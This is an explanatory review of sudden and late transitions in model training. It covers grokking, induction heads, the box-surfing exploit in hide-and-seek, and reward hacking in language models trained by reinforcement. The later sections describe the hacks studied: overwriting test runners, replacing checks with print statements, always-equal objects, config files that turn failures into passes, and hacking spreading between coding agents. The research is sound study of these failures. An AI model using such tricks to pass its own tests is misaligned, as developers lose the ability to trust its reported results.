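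One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump in their training loss. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could look up the preceding token, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For the largest models, the evidence was a correlation across about 15 checkpoints.

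The window came only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through a large run. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict the timing:

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens the model has trained on when the heads appear, $B$ is the number of texts in each batch, $C$ is the length of each text in tokens, and $T$ is about 574,000. The heads should appear after about 46 million tokens with batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, and after about 820 million with batches of 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

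Induction heads are therefore evidence that language models go through abrupt internal changes, but not that these changes happen late in training. The new circuit is also mainly an addition, and nothing suggests that it replaced an established way of doing the same task. It did make some predictions worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the model became less able to predict the first "Mrs Potter".

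### Many small transitions in a smooth curve

The two halves of the induction circuit are useful only together, and Nanda and Lieberum expected circuits to form abruptly in such cases. They tested a strict case by training small models on random numbers that included a repeated stretch, where knowing the preceding number doesn't help by itself, and the circuit still formed.

They suspected that it grows from a trace present in the random starting weights. A head that spreads its attention evenly across the previous 50 tokens takes 2 per cent of its output from the most recent one. A later head can make slight use of that trace, which is enough for training to begin strengthening both heads.

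From the way such circuits form, Nanda and Lieberum conjectured that "phase transitions are everywhere", and that the smooth loss curve of a large model is the sum of many small ones. In symbols,

$$L(t) = L_\infty + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g_i}{1+e^{(t-t_i)/s}}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the final loss, $g_i$ is the amount by which skill $i$ lowers the loss, $t_i$ is the step at which the skill is half formed, and $s$ sets how long it takes to form. Suppose a model learns 1,000 equally valuable skills, spaced evenly over 100,000 steps, and each takes about 1,000 steps to form. About ten skills are forming at any moment, and each accounts for a thousandth of the total improvement. The loss then falls in what looks like a straight line, although every skill arrived abruptly.

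When Nanda and Lieberum trained a small model to add five-digit numbers, the loss on each of the six digits of the answer dropped separately. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports something similar in a version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, that was trained to suppress attention to grammatical structure. Its ability to use surrounding words improved in a series of sudden jumps, starting with the longest stretches of text, while its loss on held-out text fell smoothly.

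Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such transitions without deciding beforehand which skills to test. They followed the loss on each example separately, then divided each change in loss among different directions of movement in the weights. If the weights move by $\Delta w$ between two checkpoints, the share that belongs to direction $b$ is approximately

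$$(b \cdot \nabla L)\,(b \cdot \Delta w)$$

They then grouped examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. On three-digit addition, grouping by the ordinary loss recovered only the position of each digit, while grouping by direction also recovered the skill of carrying a one. They also report interpretable groups in an English language model.

Their formula dates a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, but every curve has such a moment, even one that improves gradually. So the dates alone do not show that each skill arrived abruptly. A smooth total curve does not favour the conjecture either, since gradual learning of every skill would produce the same curve. Even if the conjecture is right, a model could abruptly gain many skills while keeping every earlier method intact.

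### Delayed generalization during pretraining

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* makes the most direct claim that grokking happens during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The researchers examined ten checkpoints, roughly 120,000 steps apart, of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. For each of four subjects (mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry), they took 10,000 texts from the training data and 10,000 test questions.

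The researchers counted a text as memorized from the checkpoint at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They grouped texts by that checkpoint, grouped questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, and matched the groups by similarity of content. In the matched pairs they display, the loss on the texts levelled off before the answers to the questions improved. The delay was longer for groups that the model memorized later. They call this local grokking because the change happened at different times for different groups.

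Part of the pattern follows from the grouping, because a group's accuracy is bound to jump at a checkpoint if it contains only questions that the model began to answer reliably there. The real finding is the order of the two events, which depends on the matching and on where the researchers set the threshold for a low loss. A low loss is also weak evidence of memorization in a model that sees each text about once. The researchers note that the loss on a text can level off before the model has trained on it, in which case the model must be drawing on what it learned from other texts.

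*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* raises a further problem. The OLMoE researchers briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so the improvement may not have come from pretraining alone.

The more interesting OLMoE result concerns the model's internal routing. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its components, so researchers can record the route each input takes. Routes for different texts grew more alike after the loss on those texts had levelled off, especially in the early layers, while in the last layer they grew more varied. The similarity of the routes tracked test accuracy closely, with absolute correlations of at least 0.92 in every subject, while the training loss did not. With ten checkpoints at most, any two quantities that drift steadily will correlate strongly. Still, the changing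 routes suggest that the model kept reorganizing how it handled text it already predicted well. It is unclear whether the model replaced one method with another or refined the one it had.

The grammar experiment in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* has a cleaner design but uses much smaller models, with 35, 60 and 130 million weights. The researchers trained them for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested whether the models preferred a correct sentence, such as "The mushroom went bad", to an incorrect one, such as "The mushroom gone bad". They counted a pair as exposed if the crucial phrase from either sentence, here "the mushroom went" or "the mushroom gone", appeared word for word in the training text.

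On five types of grammatical contrast, models with 60 million weights usually reached 80 per cent accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they did on unexposed pairs. The delay did not appear when the same pairs were split at random into groups of the same sizes. The models' preference for the correct sentence also grew when measured on a continuous scale, so the scoring rule did not create the effect.

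These random divisions rule out group size as the explanation, but not word frequency. Phrases that appear in 200 million tokens tend to contain common words, and a model learns how those words behave sooner. The researchers also chose the five contrasts from 67 by excluding those that the models learned too early or never learned well, so it is hard to say how typical the delay is. The whole experiment also covers only the very beginning of training for a large model. It shows a model extending a rule from familiar phrases to unfamiliar ones without abandoning a skill.

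### Reasoning that appears after long overtraining

The closest parallel to arithmetic grokking in a language-like task is reasoning that combines two stored facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that transformers reliably learned to do this without writing out the steps, but only after training far beyond overfitting. The researchers argue that their training mixture of basic and inferred facts is a good model of some parts of pretraining, though they accept that it is some distance from practice.

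He and colleagues needed about a million steps to obtain the same ability, and they examined what the long training had changed. On the kinds of question the network had practised, it followed the same route before and after grokking. Late training brought the remaining facts, which the network had only memorized, into a structure that already existed. The early method survived and came to cover more cases, although from the outside it looks as if reasoning replaced memory.

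That differs from modular addition, where the network discarded its memorized table, and it suggests that a late jump in test accuracy can come from the network using an existing circuit in new ways. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) tried to obtain this kind of reasoning on a set of real-world questions, but its method depends on adding specially constructed training data that ordinary pretraining lacks.

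### In-context learning that appears and fades

Some transitions go in the opposite direction. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a 12-layer network to label images of handwritten characters. Each input showed eight labelled images and then an unlabelled one. Some of the eight always showed the same character as the last image, so the network could copy the label from a match. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize each character's label.

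To see which method the network used, Singh and colleagues randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters in each test input, so the network could not rely on memorized labels. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and later dropped back, while training accuracy stayed perfect and training loss continued to fall. The researchers ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000, before the peak, and had seen no decline.

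They called this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the network gave up a flexible method for a narrow one. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights preserved in-context learning for as long as they trained the network, so the flexible method seems to have needed smaller weights. The network switched because the narrow method still lowered the training loss slightly, long after both methods gave the right answer every time. The researchers suspect that attention never matches two images quite perfectly, so a remembered label can give a slightly more confident answer.

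Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer network small enough to analyze in detail. They swapped the labels of the two example images in each test input. When the network relied most on the examples in its input, it followed the swapped labels nearly every time. By the end of training, it ignored the swap and gave the label it had learned. The two methods always give the same answer on the training examples.

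The late method did not rely on memory alone, since it still needed the right label to appear somewhere in the input. Much of the circuit also survived. When the researchers gave earlier checkpoints the second layer of the finished network, all but those from the very start of training behaved almost exactly as before. The reversal came from the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the preceding token to attending to the current one, so a large change in behaviour required changing only part of the circuit.

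In that network, in-context learning and the method that eventually replaced it helped each other form because they shared the second layer. The network kept in-context learning when the unlabelled image was an exact copy of one of the examples, so fading was not inevitable.

These are the clearest known cases of an early solution disappearing while training continued unchanged, but they come from small networks and a task designed for the experiments. As of 2023, Singh and colleagues had not tested large language models. They had found that fading came later when the network had more characters to learn and when some characters were much more common than others, up to a point. Natural language has both properties, which might explain why nobody had reported the effect in large models. These properties might equally delay it so long that it never happens in practice.

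*Dual Process Learning* (2024) provides some evidence from ordinary text. It studied how BERT-style models work out whether a word is a noun or an adjective. The models' ability to do this from sentence structure alone, for a word they had never seen, fell to chance after fairly few training steps. A form of in-context learning that also draws on what the model knows about the word faded much more slowly. So a useful general ability can disappear during language training, although the form that used structure alone disappeared early.

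### Old mechanisms that change their role

Some small networks learn several methods in turn during training. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on sequences of symbols, each with its own random rule about what tends to come next. After A B A B A B A, a model that counts single symbols would favour A, which has occurred four times to B's three, while one that counts pairs would predict B, which has followed A every time. The transformers first gave each symbol equal probability, then counted single symbols, and then switched rapidly to counting pairs. The simpler method seemed to delay the better one. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) likewise found several phases, with a different circuit in each, when a model had to work out a task from examples.

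The best evidence for replacement in actual language models comes from Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights on tasks where the prompt gives ten examples and the model must complete an eleventh. Besides induction heads, these models contain function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so the examples made no sense, then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts. If this restored the right answer, the head was carrying information about the task.

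Removing function-vector heads from the fully trained models badly damaged performance on these tasks. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads that did not also carry task information did about as little harm as removing random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt then examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models, an open family with published checkpoints from throughout training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads began to appear at about step 16,000, 11 per cent of the way through, and strengthened until the end. Many of them had started as induction heads, and their copying declined as their new role grew. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that turned into induction heads.

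They suggest that either those heads first learn simple copying as a step towards a later method and then abandon it, or they do both jobs and score lower on a pure copying test because their attention is divided. They think the removal results count against the second reading, because function-vector heads with little copying behaviour also mattered. But these heads could have developed differently, and some never showed much copying. Removal tests on the finished models also cannot show which heads mattered at step 1,000.

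Even on the first reading, this change was gradual and improved performance on the same tasks. Accuracy rose throughout training, many other induction heads remained, and nobody has reported a sudden reversal of behaviour like the one on swapped labels. The evidence suggests that language models rebuild some of their internal mechanisms well after those mechanisms first work, but calling this grokking would be a stretch.

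### What a large run would have to record

No published study has followed a specific, well-established method in a large language model until another displaced it. Existing checkpoints could support part of such a study. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the OLMo models, another open family, come with a checkpoint from every 1,000 steps. The first checkpoint is too late to show induction heads forming, but the rest are frequent enough to look for changes later in training.

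Researchers could best look for late transitions with tests on which two methods give different answers. For example, a prompt could label several cheerful reviews "negative" and several angry ones "positive", then ask for the label of a new review. A model that learns from the prompt would follow the reversed labels, while one that relies on the usual meaning of the words would not. Researchers could run many such tests on every checkpoint, along with ordinary questions on which both methods give the same answer. If the model followed the reversed labels for a large part of the run and then stopped, while its scores on the ordinary questions held steady, it would have abandoned an early solution, as the small networks did.

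They would also need to disable the same heads at every checkpoint, to see whether a behaviour that looks constant has come to depend on different parts of the model. They would need the developers' record of the training data too, because developers often change the mixture of text during a run, and that alone could make a method disappear. A steady result would only cover runs of that length, since researchers who stopped at 500,000 steps missed the fading of in-context learning.

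## Exploits that appear late in multi-agent training

The clearest case of an exploit appearing late in a long training run is in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). The researchers, at OpenAI, trained small networks to play hide-and-seek against one another in a simulated physical world. After about 110 million games, they thought the agents had run out of new strategies. After about 380 million, the agents began doing something the researchers had not known their simulator allowed.

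### The game and its six stages

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects. At every later step, each hider receives a reward of +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10.

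An agent can move in any direction, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps.

All the agents use copies of the same network, which has about 1.6 million weights, so each team always faces opponents that have trained as long as it has. Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Team | Games played when it began |
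|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | from the start |
| Building a fort from boxes and walls, and locking the boxes | hiders | 25 million |
| Carrying a ramp to the fort and jumping in | seekers | 100 million |
| Dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them | hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building the fort | hiders | 458 million |

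The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also gives a slightly later figure for box surfing, almost 390 million. All the counts are approximate. When Baker and colleagues measured training speed separately, the agents took 132 million games, or 34 hours, to learn to lock the ramps away. Even by that higher count, the wait from then until box surfing was nearly twice as long as all the training before it.

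### Box surfing and other physics exploits

Locking a ramp stops it from moving, but an agent can still climb it. The seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box, which is too high to climb without a ramp. A seeker then grabbed the box it stood on, rode it to the fort and jumped in.

A person could not do this. Someone who stands on a crate and pulls at it goes nowhere, because the pull of the hands and the push of the feet cancel out. In the simulator, however, the command to move applies a force directly to the agent, even when its feet are off the ground. If an agent of mass $m$ holds on to a box of mass $M$, and the force $F$ is large enough to overcome friction, the two accelerate together at

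$$a = \frac{F}{m+M} - \mu g$$

where $\mu$ measures the friction between box and floor and $g$ is the strength of gravity. The force acts like a small jet engine on the agent's back.

Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last new strategy, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers were still rewarded for keeping the hiders in view, and they did so by exploiting a loophole in the simulated physics. They could do this because the hiders had locked the ramps in places where the seekers could still use them.

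OpenAI warns in its account of the project that agents often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. The technology site Packt Hub reproduced OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, which has three besides box surfing. In rare cases, when nothing penalized leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran with it endlessly. Hiders also exploited the physics of contact between objects to remove ramps from the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The list is evidence that agents find flaws in a simulator, but it does not date these exploits, so it cannot show that they appear late in training.

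In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders instead learned to push the seekers, who can't move during the preparation phase, into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

### Why new strategies kept paying

In ordinary training, the loss is a fixed function of the weights, but in hide-and-seek the seekers' reward also depends on the actions of the hiders, who are learning too. Baker and colleagues call the result an autocurriculum, a series of new tasks that the competing agents create for one another.

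A table with invented numbers shows how this works. Each entry is the percentage of time that the seekers can see a hider. Hiders do slightly worse against simple chasing when they spend time locking objects.

| Seekers' strategy | Hiders run | Hiders build a fort | Fort, with ramps locked | Fort, with ramps and all boxes locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 80 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Carry a ramp | 70 | 70 | 15 | 20 |
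| Surf on a box | 50 | 60 | 60 | 20 |

When the seekers only chase, the hiders do best to build a fort. The seekers then do best to bring a ramp, and the hiders do best to lock the ramps. After that, the seekers do best to surf on boxes, and the hiders do best to lock everything. The main reward alone makes each of these strategies the best response to the one before it.

The table also shows why an exploit can be worthless for a long time and then become valuable. Surfing does 10 points worse than carrying a ramp against an ordinary fort, so training would discourage it. Once the hiders lock the ramps, surfing does 45 points better than anything else. A developer who measured surfing's value early in the run would have found no reason to worry about it.

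Agents may keep a defence only as long as they face the threat it counters. If the seekers in the table stopped surfing and went back to using ramps, the hiders would do better to stop locking the boxes, and once they did, surfing would work again.

This explains why the exploit became worth learning, but not why learning it took another 270 million games. Surfing requires a long sequence of actions, and a seeker that completes half of them gains nothing. Suppose a seeker must get five steps right by luck, with a 1-in-20 chance at each. It would succeed about once in 3.2 million games, and the network would have to learn from those rare successes. Baker and colleagues make the same general point that tool use is hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward.

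### How this differs from grokking

The arithmetic networks changed while their training data stayed the same. Weight decay or the small remaining training loss drove the change. Baker and colleagues also used weight decay in hide-and-seek, but with a coefficient of 0.000001, compared with 1 in most of the OpenAI arithmetic runs. The main reward is enough to explain each new hide-and-seek strategy, because each one beat what the other team was doing.

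Performance had not settled the way it does before grokking either, although the researchers had the impression that the run had settled. A network that is about to grok already answers every training question correctly, whereas the seekers were usually shut out of the forts once the hiders had locked the ramps away, so they still had a lot of reward to gain.

Reward is a poor guide to whether learning has stopped. Because one team's gain is the other's loss, a steady score could mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. The hiders' reward kept falling even as they learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These figures rose clearly when the hiders began building forts, but box surfing only slightly increased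 box movement. Nobody looked inside the network for a partly learned version of surfing, as Nanda and colleagues did for the rule of modular addition, so it is unknown whether the skill was developing during the long period before it appeared.

The agents mostly kept their old strategies. By the end, hiders locked the boxes and ramps and still built a fort, and seekers had to climb ramps in order to surf. The main strategy that disappeared was carrying a ramp to the fort, which the hiders had made impossible. This is much closer to building on earlier strategies than to what the arithmetic networks did when they replaced a memorized table with a rule.

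Memory tests on networks saved at each of the six stages give one sign that something was lost internally. In one test, an agent watched six boxes slide behind walls to the left or right, and the researchers trained a small add-on to read from the agent's memory how many had gone each way. The network from the running-and-chasing stage did extremely well, better than all the later ones. In another test, the agent had to find a box, lock it and return to the start. Performance on this task rose steadily, and the final network did 20 per cent better than the earliest. Later training therefore improved one kind of memory while weakening another, although the game never rewarded counting boxes as such.

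### How inevitable the stages were

Long training did not always lead to the exploit. Several small changes to the set-up stopped the sequence before it reached the exploit, rather than only changing how long the exploit took to appear.

Whether the agents learned to lock the ramps depended on batch size, the amount of experience behind each update. Halving it from the usual 64,000 short segments of play to 32,000 hardly changed the number of games they needed. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never learned to do it in the games allotted, plausibly because rare successes are harder to tell from noise in a small batch.

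The walls also affected how many stages appeared. With random walls, all six appeared, even when every game had one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, larger teams got through four stages, but single hiders and seekers got through only two, with the hiders running about and using boxes as movable shields. Although the game and reward were the same, these seekers never came to need a ramp or a box to surf on.

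Baker and colleagues also changed a part of training that does not affect the rules. A second network estimates how well each agent will do, and it normally sees the whole arena. When the researchers restricted it to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never got beyond carrying ramps.

Two later projects reproduced the earlier stages, but Yi Wu, one of the original researchers, worked on both, so neither was independent. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with their own software, and their agents learned to lock the ramps up to five times faster than OpenAI's had. On a map twice the size, the agents took almost twice as long with the same computing power. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* reports four stages in a simpler version with one ramp and one box.

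Neither Mei and colleagues nor this 2023 work on the simpler version reports box surfing. That is only weak evidence that agents did not learn it, because Mei and colleagues measured only how long it took to reach ramp locking, and with a single box, there is little left to surf on once the hiders have used it to block a door.

The time an agent needs also depends on its prior knowledge. *AgentGarten* (2026) replayed a one-against-one version of the game with agents built on a pretrained model. These agents wrote down lessons after each round of five games and read them before the next, rather than learning through reinforcement. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using ramps by round 10, within about 50 games. *AgentGarten* cautions against comparing efficiency directly, since a pretrained model starts with knowledge of what ramps are for. It reports no box surfing.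 Common sense is enough to suggest climbing a ramp, but not that a simulator lets an agent drag the box it is standing on.

### Long runs with language models

Developers now train language models against or alongside one another too, often with one model writing problems and another solving them. The closest parallel to hide-and-seek comes from Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Their Conjecturer writes theorems, and their Solver tries to prove each one eight times, with a computer checking the proofs. If the Solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the Conjecturer earns

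$$R = 1 - s$$

but it earns nothing for theorems that the Solver never proves or for the easiest 30 per cent. A theorem that the Solver proves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, whether it is instructive or merely convoluted.

Over a long run, the Conjecturer learned to produce convoluted theorems. The share with conclusions of the form "A or B or C" rose to over 80 per cent, and these theorems did not help the Solver with the problems it was meant to learn to solve. The pressure is probably similar to that in hide-and-seek. As the Solver improves, theorems that once earned high rewards become too easy, and adding alternatives to the conclusion is a simple way to make new ones harder.

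Bailey and colleagues say they saw this degradation only because they trained longer than earlier researchers. Their main experiment went through its set of problems more than 230 times and produced over 6 billion tokens. They largely prevented the problem by adding a Guide, a model that scores each theorem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved problem. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) also describes the drift towards artificially complex theorems as a known problem with this kind of training.

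Other failures come much earlier. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short programs and predict their output. In some runs, they rewarded predictions for agreement, so that if $k$ of 16 answers matched, each earned $k/16$. Without a filter to reject programs that failed to run or gave inconsistent output, the model learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer every time. Its accuracy fell from about 14 per cent to under 1 per cent, while its reward approached the maximum. With the filter, accuracy rose to 67 per cent or more under the same reward. The seekers punished the hiders for every weakness, but a model rewarded for agreeing with itself has no opponent to push it out of the exploit.

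Competition can also discourage exploits. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model learned to write prompts that elicit harmful answers while another learned to resist them. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate, but its rewritten prompts became much less faithful to the originals, which suggests it was succeeding by changing the task. A defender trained against fixed attacks seemed nearly perfect but did poorly on unfamiliar ones. Training the two together produced more robust models, because each improvement in the defence changed which attacks were rewarded.

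An exploit can spread between agents late in a conversation, without any further gradient descent. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed coding models programs written by a model that had learned to cheat on its tests. One trick was to add a configuration file that made failed tests count as passes. After seeing ten such programs, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 per cent. On hard tasks, Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents. In some chains, cheating became more common after the original cheating agent had left, as the justifications in the code became more persuasive.

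It is harder to say how often long training runs produce late exploits. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains one model to set tasks that another must solve with software tools, found reward hacking rare, and rarer still with stronger starting models. But its smaller models stopped improving within a few rounds, which left little time for an exploit to develop. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model on team games and reports no late exploits. Self-play raised its win rate from 57 to 69 per cent in 40 steps, but over longer training it was less stable than training one learner with fixed teammates against a fixed opponent, a setup whose best checkpoint came at step 180. In hide-and-seek, box surfing had not appeared by 300 million games, and few of these language-model runs have lasted long enough to rule out a similar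 exploit.

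## Exploits that appear while language models are trained by reinforcement

Language models rewarded for passing tests usually find a flaw in the tests much sooner than the hide-and-seek agents found box surfing. In most experiments on small open models, hacking takes over within tens or hundreds of training steps. An exploit can still resemble a grokked rule, because the order of events matters more than the number of steps. It does so if the model first settles on an honest method that works, and further training under the same reward then replaces that method with the exploit.

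### An exploit that fails before it works

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. Wu and Tang let the models overwrite the function that runs the tests, but never prompted them to. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step.

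Phi-4-mini and Llama both tried to rewrite the tests from the first step. This mostly failed for about ten steps because the new tests still checked the answer, and the models' own programs could not pass them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements, which cannot fail. The same three phases appeared in five runs of each model with different random seeds. At the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9 per cent of test problems and Llama on 78.9 per cent.

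The models found the exploit early, then spent about fifteen steps on an honest method that never worked well, and returned to the exploit once they had a version that worked. Viewed alone, the middle phase looks like an honest method giving way to an exploit. A developer who compared step 5 with step 15 would have seen less tampering at step 15 and might have concluded that the problem was going away.

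The models became worse at solving problems honestly. When Wu and Tang took away access to the tests, the Phi-4-mini that had learned to hack solved 1.2 per cent of the LeetCode test problems, the kind on which hacking had earned the reward, compared with 15.2 per cent for a copy trained without the loophole. The gap was smaller on HumanEval, a set of easier programming problems, where the hacking model solved 57.3 per cent and the copy 68.2 per cent.

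### Why scarce honest reward favours the exploit

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest attempts earned so little reward. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of them, did go back. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, testing five limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

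The training algorithm accounts for much of this. Wu and Tang used GRPO, a common method that compares the attempts at one problem with each other. Each attempt gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. The larger the advantage, the more the update raises the probability of that attempt.

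Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, and the only one that passes does so by rewriting the tests. If the other 15 all earn the same low reward, the exploit's advantage is 3.87. If eight honest attempts had also passed, all nine passing attempts would have an advantage of 0.88. The exploit would then be reinforced less than a quarter as strongly, and the honest solutions together would be reinforced eight times as strongly as the exploit. At 256 attempts per step, an exploit that occurs in one attempt in a thousand appears about once every four steps, so a rare exploit can spread quickly on hard problems.

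The AI company Prime Intellect studied the effect of rarity by planting an exploit that had nothing to do with the task. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and secretly earned extra reward for using a particular word:

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
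|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent of stories when the run ended at step 100, and was still climbing. Its initial rarity delayed the exploit but did not prevent it, and an exploit could appear late in a long run for the same reason. But these exploits were single words, and a trick with several steps, like box surfing, could be far rarer at the start.

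Prime Intellect then varied the difficulty of the honest task, which was to write short essays that followed rules such as avoiding commas. The hidden word was now "silver". When an essay had to satisfy every rule to score at all, the honest score stayed near zero, and "silver" appeared in half the essays at step 38. When only the easiest rule applied, the honest score was perfect from the start, and "silver" appeared in half the essays at step 47. In two versions where the model could steadily improve its honest score, the word took 58 and 77 steps to appear in half the essays.

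The version with the perfect honest score is the closest of these to a late transition, because the model changed its behaviour even though it had nothing left to learn about its official task. But it could still raise its total reward by using the word, whereas the arithmetic networks could barely improve their performance on the training data.

The order of the problems may matter for a similar reason. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems to forecast when hacking would become dominant. Hacking tended to come earlier when training started with easy problems. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct solutions are rarer and compete less with the hacks the model has already found.

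### Honest solving that rises and then collapses

Honest solving never became established in Wu and Tang's runs on hard problems. It did in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained on competitive programming problems in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. The model's reward was the share of tests it passed in an incomplete set with three loopholes. It could return an object that compares as equal to anything, so that every check of the answer succeeds, end the program before the tests finished, or add a file that interferes with how the tests run. The researchers used a complete set of tests only for measurement.

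Early in training, most solutions that did well on the flawed tests also did well on the complete ones. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent, while the rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86 per cent. During the shift from honest solutions to hacks, solutions that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones became more common. The share of outright hacks reached 25 per cent at about step 164 and levelled off near 65 per cent.

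This is the clearest published case of an exploit displacing an honest method, because the honest method had worked on nearly half the problems. The shift to the exploit also looks gradual. When the tests miss the difference, a solution that cuts corners gets as much reward as a thorough one, so nothing in the reward discourages the first move away from honest solving. But the honest method had not settled, since it improved until about step 100 and was already declining when hacking became common.

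Beigi and colleagues also looked for signs that the exploit was developing before the model used it often. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether some mechanism could let it pass while being wrong. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The scores for the three questions crossed a set threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The model could explain exploits about 60 steps before it regularly used them. Measurements of its internal activity crossed their thresholds a few steps before the scores did.

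The model reads in the second and third questions that the tests may be limited, so its scores on them measure what it can work out when prompted. A good code reviewer would also score well on these questions. The first skill to appear, judging whether a program is correct, is one developers want.

The model's stated reasoning about a fixed set of hacks also changed. At step 40, it presented 82 per cent of them as correct solutions. By step 200, it did so for only 14 per cent and described the output as wrong for 74 per cent. Some early hacks may therefore have been mistakes that happened to earn reward, which the model later repeated even though its reasoning identified them as wrong.

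To test the effect of a better reward, the researchers copied the model at step 180, when it was hacking about 40 per cent of the time, and trained the copy on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, while honest solving recovered. But the model still answered all three questions well for about 73 per cent of the known exploits. When the researchers switched back to the flawed tests after 80 steps on the complete ones, hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

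Each method therefore survived while the model used the other, and the reward determined which one it used. The memorized table in modular addition did not survive, but the reinforcement learning runs lasted only a few hundred steps, which may be too few for an unused method to disappear.

Larger models also hacked more. In the same set-up, a version with 1.5 billion weights ended at 8 per cent hacking, one with 7 billion at 48 per cent, and the one with 14 billion at 65 per cent. The smallest model might be unable to carry out the exploits, or it might need longer to find them. It is unclear which, because all three had the same training budget.

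### Exploits learned before reinforcement began

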